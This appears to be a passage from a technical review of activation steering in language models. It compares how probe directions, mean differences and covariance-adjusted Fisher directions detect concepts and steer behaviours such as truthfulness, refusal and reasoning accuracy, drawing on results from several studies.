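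Under rotation, an intermediate direction beat Δμ for truthfulness by 73% in LLaMA and 40% in Qwen. The gate probably exaggerates these gains. With the direction at 10τ, the gate opened twice as far on the truthfulness prompts as on the neutral sentences in LLaMA, and four times as far in Qwen. With Δμ, it opened about equally on both. The intermediate directions therefore steered the truthfulness prompts more strongly than their side effect on neutral text suggested. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), addition and ungated rotation gave similar results when both brought activations to the same, fairly small alignment with the concept, which also points to the gate as the cause.

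### Predicting the effect from the cosine with Δμ

Sadeghi and Becker tested a simple explanation of their steering curves. Suppose the behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along Δμ. A push of length a along w_λ then has an effect proportional to a·cos(w_λ, Δμ). At an equal side effect, the effect relative to that of Δμ should be

(a_λ/a_Δμ)·cos(w_λ, Δμ)

where a_λ is the strength at which w_λ reaches the budget and a_Δμ is the strength at which Δμ does. The formula needs no steering measurement for w_λ, only its cosine and its side effect. For truthfulness it gave the following predictions.

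| Model | At τ, predicted / measured | At 10τ | At 100τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Qwen | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 1.11 / 1.12 |
| Gemma | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 1.07 | 0.58 / 1.03 |

The direction at τ steers weakly because its cosine with Δμ is low, between 0.25 and 0.46 across all six combinations. It disturbs neutral text somewhat less than Δμ, but within the budget it can be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which doesn't make up for the low cosine. At 100τ, the stronger push can outweigh the lower cosine. For example, a direction with a cosine of 0.95 that can be pushed 1.2 times as hard has a predicted effect 1.14 times that of Δμ. An intermediate direction can therefore beat Δμ even if only the component along Δμ steers.

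For sentiment in LLaMA, the measured effect at 100τ was 1.29, compared with a prediction of 1.12. Some of the push perpendicular to Δμ must also have steered the model, even though this test used the unmatched texts.

In Gemma the predictions were far too low almost everywhere. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large inert component in Gemma's Δμ, which neither separates the classes nor changes the behaviour. As a made-up example, let Δμ be (1, 2), and suppose that both the behaviour and the side effect depend only on the first coordinate. The direction (1, 0) has a cosine of 0.45 with Δμ. But most of Δμ's length lies along the inert coordinate, so we can apply it 2.2 times as strongly before reaching the budget. At that point both directions have moved the first coordinate equally far and steer equally well, while the formula predicts a ratio of 0.45/2.2, or 0.2. If activations also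 vary widely along the inert coordinate, Δμ will be a poor probe but still steer well.

Sadeghi and Becker report that the formula finds the position of the steering plateau in all six combinations. Their results roughly support this for LLaMA and Qwen, but not for Gemma. The predicted value at Δμ is 1 by definition, and Gemma's predicted values at 10τ and 100τ are all below 0.9, but its measured peaks were between 10τ and 32τ.

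Luo and colleagues measured how the steering effect varied with cosine across 960 directions in Qwen3-14B, most of them random to some degree. They steered the model to resist sycophancy and scaled each push so that the side effects were nearly equal. The steering effect rose with the cosine, but not proportionally. Directions with a cosine of about 0.30 had 73% of the effect of Δμ, and those with a cosine of 0.90 had 97%. Even directions with a cosine near zero had 29%, perhaps because many kinds of disturbance made this model less sycophantic.

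These figures cover one behaviour at one layer, and some of the low-cosine directions may have needed stronger steering to reach the same side effect. They differ sharply from the truthfulness results in LLaMA and Qwen, where directions with similarly low cosines had at most about a quarter of the effect of Δμ. The cosine with Δμ can help explain a steering curve, but the curve still needs to be measured.

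### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

A concept direction from one model can't be used directly in another, because the two activation spaces have different coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps that predict one model's activations from another's on neutral text. A steering vector is a displacement, so they converted it with the map from the source model to the target. A probe has to score the target's activations, so they used the reverse map to convert those activations to the source's coordinates and then applied the original probe.

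A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probe. A transferred Δμ kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own Δμ, and this share was smaller than the probe's in 11 of 12 cases. The two percentages are hard to compare because they measure different things and AUROC changes little near its ceiling. When Sadeghi and Becker converted AUROC into the distance between the classes in standard deviations, the probes kept 65% to 79%, which was a larger share than Δμ kept in nine cases. Under the rules they had fixed in advance, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may account for part of the steering loss.

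*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) transferred probes between two small Pythia models and steering vectors between two sizes of Gemma, so its results cannot show whether probes or steering vectors transfer better.

Using the wrong transfer rule weakened Gemma's mean difference (Δμ) the most. It steered LLaMA and Qwen 62% to 81% as strongly as their own mean differences did when transferred as a displacement, but had almost no effect or a slightly negative one when transferred as a probe.

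### Proxies, and one estimate of each direction

The steering sweep covered two concepts in three mid-sized models. For truthfulness, both the directions and the tests came from TruthfulQA, so a direction could score higher by fitting that dataset's quirks. Sadeghi and Becker also didn't test steering methods that learn the intervention from data.

Luo and colleagues tested steering vectors on 1,024 new items based on factual claims. They measured truthfulness as a margin between answers, which can grow without changing which answer the model prefers. In Qwen3-14B, steering raised the margin by 0.37 on average but did not reliably raise the share of correct choices. It did not reliably improve the margin or the accuracy in either of two other models.

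The side-effect budget is also a proxy, because it covers only the next token after neutral sentences. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models along mean differences and chose strengths that kept losses on three capability tests within a fixed limit. Some of these interventions still damaged abilities that the tests didn't cover, and the effects carried over unevenly to free text.

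Sadeghi and Becker estimated each direction only once. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the held-out questions and reviews, so the intervals don't show how much the directions would change with new training examples. The experiment therefore tests target mismatch but doesn't measure sampling noise.

Noise could still have shifted the peaks. With more examples, the best λ for detection would probably fall below τ, which would widen the gap. But noise that barely affects AUROC can still use up part of a steering vector's side-effect budget. That would also push the best λ for steering upward, so some of the measured gap might close with more data.

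## Do other comparisons of probes and mean differences agree?

Sadeghi and Becker's sweep varies λ, whereas most other studies compare one probe with one mean difference, using the software's default regularization or a value chosen by a tuning rule. The mean difference usually steers better, but some studies find that the two directions are almost the same, and one finds that a covariance-adjusted direction works better.

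### Early results on truthfulness

Using a mean difference for control is older than language-model steering. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Larsen and colleagues (2016), who used mean differences to find directions for visual attributes in an image generator.

Kenneth Li and co-authors compared the mean difference with a probe direction in 2023, when they introduced inference-time intervention. The method fits a linear probe to the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that move information between tokens. It then shifts only the heads whose probes best separate true from false answers. Although they used probe accuracy to choose the heads, they used the mean difference as the direction of the shift because it produced more truthful answers than the probe's weight vector.

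Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reached a similar conclusion in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). Mean-difference and logistic directions classified unfamiliar true and false statements about equally well, but shifting activations along the mean-difference direction had more effect on whether the model treated a statement as true. Both results concern truthfulness. Im and Li object that earlier comparisons used a single dataset or simple tasks such as classifying true and false statements.

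### AxBench: equal detection, unequal steering

Wu and colleagues built a much broader test, with 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma models. The concepts ranged from rental services to programming syntax. Each had 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. For detection, they added difficult negatives that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, they added the vector while the model answered ordinary instructions, and a language-model judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

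| Method | Detection AUROC | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference had 2.4 times the steering score. At the later layer of the larger model, the probe detected concepts better than the mean difference (0.942 against 0.921) but steered worse (0.099 against 0.158). The first principal component, the direction in which activations with the concept vary most, detected concepts poorly but steered about as well as the probe.

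These steering scores are all low. The smallest nonzero score is 1, so at most about 24% of the answers steered with the mean difference, and 10% of those steered with the probe, can have scored above zero. ReFT-r1 trains a single vector per concept both to detect the concept and to make the model produce the desired text. It did far better, so neither the mean difference nor the probe was close to the best direction available.

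Wu and colleagues chose the probe's weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each training step, based on detection AUROC for ten concepts. But they also kept the weight vector at length one during training. Shrinking a vector that is then rescaled to length one hardly changes its direction, so this tuning probably had little effect. One probe steered badly in their benchmark, but a more heavily regularized one might have steered better.

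For each concept and method, they tried 14 strengths, chose the one with the best overall score on half of the instructions, and reported its score on the other half. This is a reasonable test of practical usefulness, but it did not hold side effects equal, because each direction got its own best compromise between showing the concept and damaging the answer. They also defined strength as a multiple of the direction's largest score on the detection data. A probe that avoids high-variance directions has smaller scores, so the same multiple gives it a smaller push. The multiples ran from 0.2 to 5, which may or may not have been enough to compensate.

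### A theorem about activations, and mixed results

Im and Li prove that the mean difference is the optimal steering vector in a particular sense. Let h₊ and h₋ be the activations for the two texts in a contrastive pair. They look for the vector v that minimizes the average of

‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

which is the squared distance between the steered activation h₋ + v and its counterpart h₊. Setting the gradient to zero gives v = E[h₊ − h₋], the mean difference. The result would be the same if some dimensions counted more than others in the distance.

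The proof is correct, but it doesn't include the model's output, so it applies to activations and not to behaviour. The theorem also implies that the best multiplier for the mean difference is 1, yet Im and Li tuned the multiplier between 0.5 and 3 in their multiple-choice tests.

They compared directions for seven behaviours in a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters, including refusal, wealth seeking and willingness to be corrected. In multiple-choice questions, the mean difference beat the classifier's weight vector on all seven. Averaged over the behaviours, the model gave the target answer a probability of 71% with the mean difference and 56% with the classifier vector. (Their tables label the classifier vector "ITI", after inference-time intervention, although Li and co-authors themselves preferred the mean difference.)

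The gap may come more from the vectors' lengths than from their directions. Im and Li plotted the activations for one behaviour and found that the two vectors had similar directions, but the classifier vector was much shorter. They had set its length to the standard deviation of the activations along it, and even their largest multiplier, 3, may not have offset the difference in length. They did not compare the directions at equal side effects, and they did not report tuning a penalty for the classifier.

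Another of their results suggests that the mean difference simply moved activations further. On questions where the model already preferred the target answer, steering with the mean difference lowered that answer's probability by 7 to 53 percentage points, depending on the behaviour, while the classifier vector raised it by 1 to 12 points. A large shift can move an activation past the region where steering has the intended effect, and activations that start near the target overshoot most easily.

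The mean difference does less well on free-form answers. Im and Li steered each behaviour in both directions, with multipliers of 1 and −1, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The mean difference produced the larger gap between the two grades for four behaviours, and the classifier vector did for three. But the classifier vector had the larger average gap, 1.65 points against 1.09. This was mostly due to one behaviour, willingness to be corrected, where the gaps were 7.58 and 2.28. Im and Li conclude that the mean difference works best for most behaviours, which is true by count, but these results do not show a general advantage.

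### When the two directions are almost the same

The choice between a probe and a mean difference matters little if both give nearly the same vector. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B toward honesty and compassion with directions from logistic regression. The cosine between each direction and the mean difference, averaged over layers, was 0.99 for compassion in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen.

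For the regularized discriminant, a simple bound shows when such agreement must occur. The two directions are identical if Δμ lies along a single eigenvector of Σ_W, or is spread over several eigenvectors with equal variances. If those variances differ, let e_max and e_min be the largest and smallest of them, and define

κ = (e_max + λ)/(e_min + λ)

The cosine between w_λ and Δμ is then at least 2√κ/(1 + κ). This bound is 0.98 for κ = 1.5, 0.80 for κ = 4, and only 0.20 for κ = 100. It depends only on the variances in directions where the classes differ, so the covariance can be far from spherical in other directions without lowering it. A large λ has the same effect as similar variances, because any λ above twice e_max keeps κ below 1.5.

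Logistic regression can also end up near the mean difference when the examples in each class lie close together compared with the gap between the classes. The examples nearest the decision boundary count most in its weight vector, but in this case the weighting hardly matters. If the offset isn't penalized, the vector is then close to Δμ however strong the penalty on the weights.

Herbster and colleagues' data were close to this case. They produced the two classes by giving the model opposite system prompts, such as instructions to report a mistake truthfully or to deflect questions about it. They averaged activations over all tokens in each response, which removes much of the scatter. The compassionate and dismissive responses hardly overlapped in most layers. Honest and dishonest ones overlapped more, especially in Qwen, where the cosine was lowest.

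They suggest that logistic regression may be preferable when the classes overlap, because it optimizes separation directly. That is a good reason to use it for detection, but target mismatch can also make the probe a worse steering vector when the classes overlap. Still, even a cosine of 0.80 is fairly high, and well above the cosines of the best probes in Sadeghi and Becker's experiment.

Herbster and colleagues used the usual software default for the penalty instead of tuning it. They chose the layer and steering strength that gave the highest honesty or compassion score while keeping the text at least 90% as coherent as the unsteered model's text under a benign prompt. Adding the logistic direction everywhere raised Llama's honesty score under a malicious prompt from 24 to 75 out of 100, compared with 93 under an honest prompt. The logistic and mean-difference directions have a cosine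 of 0.94, so this result is nearly as much evidence for the mean difference as for the probe.

### A Fisher direction that also sets the strength

The clearest result in favour of covariance adjustment comes from mathematical reasoning. In *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) steer a model while it works through a problem, before any answer is visible. They label a sentence in a solution by sampling ten continuations from it. The sentence counts as true if all ten reach the right answer and false if none do. They discard sentences with mixed results. They then group the examples by reasoning pattern, compute a Fisher direction for each group in selected attention heads, and steer when the model is uncertain about its next sentence.

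They then replaced the Fisher directions with mean differences in Qwen3-1.7B and left the rest of the method unchanged. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Test | No steering | Mean difference | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 79.6% | 81.5% | 82.9% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 69.2% | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| AMC23 (mathematics) | 40.0% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 65.2% | 65.9% | 67.7% |
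| MBPP+ (code) | 50.3% | 52.9% | 54.5% |

Fisher's direction did better on all five tests, though the differences are small. The largest, on AMC23, is two problems out of 40. The consistency is still some evidence for Fisher's direction, especially as the directions came from mathematics problems and also helped with code.

But Wang and colleagues use the direction both as the vector they add and to determine how strongly to add it. They score each activation along the direction and add more of the vector the further the score falls below the average for true sentences. They add nothing to activations at or above that average. With the mean difference, activations from correct reasoning were still changed 39% as strongly as those from incorrect reasoning, because the two groups' scores overlapped. Fisher's direction separated the groups better, so more of the correct reasoning was left unchanged.

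Its advantage could therefore come entirely from better detection. A cleaner test would use Fisher's direction to set the strength and compare the two vectors only for steering. Partly adjusted directions also did better than the mean difference in Sadeghi and Becker's gated rotation, but that comparison had a similar problem.

Wang and colleagues set the regularization with Ledoit and Wolf's formula rather than tuning λ for detection or steering. The estimator, as they write it, combines Σ_W with the identity matrix I, while Ledoit and Wolf's 2004 version uses τI, where τ is the average variance. With I, the effect of a given weight depends on the scale of the activations. A weight of 0.1 corresponds to λ = 0.11, which is 11τ if τ is 0.01 and 0.001τ if τ is 100. Their "Fisher" direction might therefore be close to the mean difference in some models and far from it in others. Estimating the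 covariance is easier in their setting, because one attention head's output has far fewer entries than the full hidden state.

### Attributes that are unbalanced between the classes

An attribute that is more common in one class, like review length in the earlier example, adds a component to the mean difference that is easy to work out. Suppose that the attribute shifts activations by a vector u, and that it occurs in a share p₊ of the texts with the concept and p₋ of the texts without it. It then adds

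(p₊ − p₋)·u

to Δμ. If 70% of the positive reviews and 50% of the negative ones are about restaurants, Δμ contains 0.2 times the restaurant vector. Balancing the classes removes the term, but this requires knowing which attribute to balance. When u is much longer than the concept's own vector, even a slight imbalance can dominate the result.

Covariance adjustment can reduce this problem without anyone identifying the attribute. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) whiten the activations, so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, and then fit the probe. An ordinary penalty on squared weights favours high-variance directions, because a small weight on them changes the score a lot. If v_k is the weight on the kth direction after whitening and e_k is that direction's variance before whitening,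 the ordinary penalty is the sum of v_k²/e_k. Whitening replaces this with the sum of v_k², which does not favour high-variance directions.

Holstege and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data that have one genuine feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. The spurious feature has five times the scale of the genuine one and agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. The class means differ by 2 along the genuine feature and by 8 along the spurious one, so the mean difference points mostly along the spurious feature. Fisher's formula divides these differences by the within-class variances, 0.01 for the genuine feature and 9.25 for the spurious one, so the spurious feature gets only 0.004 times the weight of the genuine one.

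They trained probes on 1,000 such examples and tested them on data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only half the time. The whitened probe was almost perfectly accurate when there were fewer noise features than examples, and it was still much better than the ordinary probe when there were more. Holstege and colleagues also found that whitening improved robustness on standard benchmarks.

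In this simulation, Fisher's direction would probably also be the better steering vector, since moving along it changes almost nothing except the genuine feature. The covariance adjustment removes an attribute that the unbalanced data had put into Δμ, whereas in the earlier example with correlated noise it added an unrelated coordinate. Real activations probably have both problems, which could be one reason a moderate λ sometimes steers best.

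The correction depends on the 10% of training examples in which the spurious feature doesn't match the label, because they give that feature a large within-class variance. If it always matched, the formula for the whitened probe would give both features equal influence after adjusting for scale.

Whitening also changes the penalty's effect. In whitened coordinates, a heavily penalized logistic probe again approaches the mean difference, but converting its weights back to raw activations gives Fisher's direction. A stronger penalty therefore moves the probe away from the raw mean difference, Δμ, instead of toward it. Holstege and colleagues set the covariance shrinkage with a later formula by Ledoit and Wolf, which adjusts each eigenvalue separately. Their study concerns classification, so the question of equal side effects does not apply.

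### Directions learned from a nonlinear classifier

Recursive feature machines, such as xRFM in the RAPTOR benchmark, find directions without assuming a linear classifier. They fit a flexible predictor of the concept and compute its gradient, the direction in which the prediction changes fastest, at every training example. They then refit the predictor with more weight on the directions in which the gradients are large. After several rounds, they use the main directions of the gradients as the steering vector.

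If the predictor were linear, its gradient would be the same weight vector everywhere, and the method would return an ordinary probe direction. The learned vector is therefore more like a filter than a pattern, so the argument about target mismatch also applies to it.

Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, used such directions to steer image generators that work by removing random noise step by step. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, 96.6% of the images came out in the requested class. The best earlier method that needed no additional training, which follows a classifier's gradient at each step, reached 77.1%.

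Their method uses both a mean difference and a learned direction, so that comparison doesn't show that the learned direction is better. In the early, noisy steps, they correct the image with the difference between two simple denoisers, one based on the target class and one on all the images. Each denoiser starts from its group's average image and adds back detail along the main directions of variation, scaled by ν/(ν + σ²), where ν is the variance in that direction and σ² is the noise level. When the noise is very strong, this factor is close to zero and only the difference between the two average images remains. At lower noise levels, they use the learned direction instead.

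### What could explain the disagreements

The language-model studies set both regularization and steering strength in different ways.

| Study | Better steering direction | Regularization | Steering strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Mean difference | Weight decay chosen by AUROC | Best overall score for each concept |
| Im and Li | Mean difference in multiple choice, mixed in free text | No reported tuning | Best of six multipliers, or fixed at 1 |
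| Herbster and colleagues | Directions mostly similar | Fixed penalty | Best trait score with coherent text |
| Wang and colleagues on reasoning | Fisher | Ledoit–Wolf formula | Set by each activation's score |

None of these comparisons matched directions by their effect on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, and none chose λ by how well the direction steered. A poor result for a probe therefore applies only to the λ used. Comparing one probe with one mean difference also can't show whether a direction between them would have been better than both, as Sadeghi and Becker found for sentiment in their original experiment.

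Differences in training data could explain most of the contrast between AxBench's results and those of Herbster and colleagues. AxBench labelled every token in a text by whether the text contained the concept, even though many of those tokens were unrelated to it. It also used the same unrelated negative texts for many concepts. Both choices leave a lot of scatter within each class, which can turn a probe's direction away from Δμ. The paired prompts and averaged responses used by Herbster and colleagues leave much less scatter.

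Steering strength could mainly explain Im and Li's multiple-choice results, because their classifier vector was so short. It is a less likely explanation for AxBench, where the probe's strength was chosen from 14 options and the probe still scored less than half as much as the mean difference.

Fisher's advantage in mathematical reasoning could come from detecting which activations to steer, or from removing attributes that happened to differ between correct and incorrect solutions. If the second explanation is correct, the mean difference (Δμ) can be the wrong target when the classes are poorly matched, which conflicts with a general preference for it.

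## When does no regularization strength give a direction that steers?

The formula for w_λ uses only the two class averages and the within-class covariance. Changing λ reweights the differences that the labelled examples contain but can't add new ones. If the labels separate the examples by something other than what drives the behaviour, or if the activations come from the wrong token or layer, every direction from Fisher's to the mean difference Δμ can fail to steer.

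### What λ can and cannot change

For a small push, the change in a behaviour is proportional to g·w_λ, where g is the gradient of the behaviour with respect to the activation. In terms of the eigenvectors of Σ_W, this is proportional to

g₁d₁/(e₁ + λ) + g₂d₂/(e₂ + λ) + …

where g_k and d_k are the components of g and Δμ along the kth eigenvector and e_k is the variance along it. Raising λ shrinks some terms more than others, but it never changes the sign of a term, and a term that is zero at one λ is zero at all of them. If the class averages don't differ along any eigenvector that affects the behaviour, no w_λ has any effect. If every nonzero term is negative, every w_λ steers the wrong way.

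Suppose the variances are 4, 1 and 1, and Δμ has components 2, 1 and 0. If the behaviour depends only on the third component, no λ gives a direction that steers, because every direction in the family has a zero third component. If the behaviour depends on the second component minus the first, Δμ steers the wrong way but Fisher's direction steers the right way, and the effect changes sign at λ = 2. One direction's failure therefore doesn't prove that the whole family fails, and most studies of failed steering have tested only one or two directions from the family.

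### Invented entities

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B 50 questions about things that do not exist, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real things. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe perfectly separated the two groups on held-out questions (AUROC 1.000). The output of one attention head also separated obscure real entities from well-known ones (AUROC 0.993), which suggests that the model's activations do not differ only because invented names look odd.

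Adding the mean difference to the activations made the model refuse less often and fabricate more answers, the opposite of the desired effect. Subtracting it might raise refusals, but would also make the activations more like those for real entities.

To compare detection with control, Galeone and colleagues built two more directions from the model's output vectors for hand-picked tokens. The detection direction favours cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The", and the refusal direction favours "No" and "cannot" over "Yes" and "The". The cosine is 0.12 between these two directions and −0.06 between the mean difference and the refusal direction. Unrelated directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value.

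The cosine of 0.12 may reflect the choice of tokens more than the model. "I" has a positive sign in both directions and "The" a negative one, while "It" is positive in one and negative in the other. If all the token vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues found cosines between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and took the consistency as evidence against such an artefact, but they used the same token lists for every model. The cosine of −0.06 is better evidence because only one of its two directions depends on a token list.

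Adding the hand-picked detection direction did lower fabrication, from about 70% to 40%. Galeone and colleagues then rotated it 15 degrees toward the refusal direction and tried harder questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. But this test compared the rotated direction with no steering, not with the unrotated direction. In a preliminary sweep on 20 invented entities, all the angles tested, from 0 to 90 degrees, gave refusal rates of 80% to 90%, and the unrotated direction gave 85%, so the rotation itself may have added little.

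They also report that the cosine does not predict whether a behaviour is steerable. Their steerable example was wrapping JSON data in code-formatting marks. A direction built from two output tokens both detected this behaviour and stopped it on every query. Yet the mean difference between activations with and without the marks was nearly perpendicular to that direction, much as it was for invented entities. The two behaviours differed in how well the controlling direction also detected them, with an AUROC of about 1 for formatting and 0.7 for invented entities. This comparison covers only two behaviours, and it requires a direction that already controls the behaviour. The models were also small, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and the intervention that worked on Gemma 2-2B did not work as well on the largest.

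### Medical errors that a probe can detect but steering does not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tested both mean differences and probe weights, so the study comes closer to testing the w_λ family. The study concerns medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. Liu calls the wrong answers to these questions "overthinking" errors, and they made up 31% of all wrong answers.

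A probe at the last token of the response distinguished overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. The signal is weak, because always guessing the larger class would give 66.7%, and the probe found only 34% of the overthinking errors. Another probe, which separated overthinking errors from correct answers, reached 81.5% accuracy.

Liu then steered the model on 1,273 test questions in 29 configurations that varied the vector, layer and strength. None reliably improved accuracy. The table includes two other kinds of intervention for comparison.

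| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Mean difference for the type of error | −0.2 |
| The same at three layers / five layers | +0.2 / −1.6 |
| Direction from the 81.5% probe, weaker / stronger push | +1.5 / −3.8 |
| Mean differences from the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Direction shared by all types of error | −12.1 |
| Removing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
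| Learned nonlinear edit | +2.8 |

The pushes were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined in detail. The same code worked for refusal, where the best setting raised refusals from 4 to 9 out of 50 borderline prompts.

Liu suggests entanglement as an explanation. On average, 88% of the squared length of the vectors for the three types of error lies along one shared direction between incorrect and correct answers. A push meant to fix one error might therefore disturb reasoning that the model needs. In support of this, removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy, while removing random directions made almost no difference on average. Liu acknowledges that the direction may instead be necessary for correct reasoning itself.

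Removing Σ_W^(−1/2)Δμ, a partly covariance-adjusted direction, lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Liu did not steer with this direction or sweep λ, so an intermediate w_λ might still have worked. That is less likely because mean differences and probe weights both failed.

For the learned edit, Liu trained a small nonlinear network to move the activations of overthinking errors toward the average activation of correct answers. Unlike a fixed vector, the network changes each activation differently. It corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct answers wrong. The gain was statistically significant, but accuracy without steering varied from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs, so the result needs replication.

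### Directions that steer although the answer is not decodable

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the reverse case for function vectors, which are mean differences between activations for prompts with worked examples of a task and prompts without them. For instance, adding the vector for "name the capital" makes a model name capitals without any examples in the prompt.

Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens, which ranks tokens by applying the model's output weights to an intermediate activation. Nadaf counted an answer as decodable if, at some layer, the lens ranked it among the top ten tokens for more than 10% of the questions. Across the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, there were 10 where steering worked but the lens could not decode the answer at any layer, and only three where the lens could decode the answer but steering failed. A nonlinear probe recovered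 the answer in five of the 10, so in those five the information was present in a form the lens could not detect.

In the most striking case, steering made a Llama model name the right capital 88% of the time, while the lens found it for at most 5.6% of the questions. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because steering counted as successful if the capital appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, whereas the lens was tested only on the next token.

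Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions rather than answers. They work best at early layers, leaving many later layers to carry out the task, and they also work on prompts with different wording. This conflicts less than it seems to with the failures of detection directions, because Nadaf tried to decode the answer, while Galeone and colleagues and Liu decoded the label that defined their contrast. A probe could presumably tell easily whether a prompt contains worked examples, and that contrast steers well because its two groups differ in what the model is about to do.

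### Telling the causes apart

A direction may fail to steer because its label marks something that accompanies the behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. For example, "invented entity" describes the question, not whether the model refuses or fabricates an answer. One test is to use only questions about invented entities and compare activations before refusals with activations before fabrications. If the direction from this comparison steers and the original does not, the original label caused the failure.

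Sadeghi and Becker came close to this case with their "unknown" concept, which they labelled from each model's own answers. Steering along its mean difference made the models abstain much more often on errors they made inconsistently, but raised abstention by only 2 to 5 percentage points on errors they repeated consistently. Steering rarely corrected an error, even when the model had given the right answer in another attempt.

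Another possibility is that later layers hardly respond to the signal that the probe detects. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure this by writing the effect of a small push v as a product of three factors:

σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv)

Here J converts a small change in the activation into changes in the logits, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output. The second, responsiveness, is small when the concept's tokens have almost no probability or nearly all of it. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

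Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the steering effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse it. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than probe directions. Low capacity is unlikely to be the problem in Liu's study, where steering changed many answers. It may be the problem in Gemma, which assigned a probability of about 99% to the first token of "Norlandia". Removing the detection component from the activation barely changed that prediction.

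The change a model needs may also depend on the input. Shafran and Geva computed the best direction for each concept separately in different contexts. In most models, two such directions for the same concept had a cosine below 0.2. A fixed vector can still work if these directions share a large enough component, but the corrections for factual errors may not share one. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, steered seven models of up to 7 billion parameters along the mean difference between right and wrong answers to trivia questions. They tried six strengths and corrected no errors. They could not tell whether the direction only correlated with correctness or whether steering at one layer and one token was too limited. A simpler explanation is that one vector can hardly supply the separate answers to hundreds of questions. Comparing a fixed vector with an edit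 that adapts to each activation, as Liu did, tests whether the needed change depends on the input.

Finally, the contrast may come from the wrong layer or token. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that a logistic probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering at early layers had no effect. Steering toward "Paris" on prompts about London worked at layer 22 but failed at layer 13, the middle of the model. Billa found that steering works best at layers where the logit lens can decode the answer. This appears to conflict with Nadaf's results, possibly because Billa's vectors promote one particular word, while function vectors start a procedure whose answer varies.

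The choice of token matters for errors that develop during a response. In Liu's study, balanced accuracy was 54.4% at the end of the prompt and 62.3% at the end of the response (guessing gives 50%). A vector from a finished response may therefore describe a state that doesn't exist yet when steering begins. But vectors from the end of the prompt failed too, so the choice of token can't be the whole explanation. The right location may not be enough either, since *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) reports that linear directions at a verified causal site had an effect that grew with steering strength but remained too small.

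### What to try instead of another λ

The easiest next step is to repeat the estimate at other layers and tokens, because it reuses the same labelled texts. Each layer needs its own direction, and the best layer for the probe may not be the best for steering. If no layer works, the contrast set is the next thing to change. Its two groups should differ in the model's behaviour, on prompts that are otherwise as similar as possible.

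A third option is to use the model's output when choosing the direction. Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the 128 directions in activation space to which the output was most sensitive. The median steering score rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. But these probes often did no better than the mean difference, so the restriction mainly corrects a weakness of ordinary probes. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) studied false statements by the language model Minerva-7B and found that a direction based on the model's Jacobian, the same kind of matrix as J, also gave better control than a probe with 77% accuracy.

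A further step is to train a direction or edit directly on the desired behaviour. ReFT-r1 learns its vector partly this way, and it steered far better than the mean difference in AxBench. But *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model's answers more accurate, including three trained adapters, and none consistently improved success on new questions.

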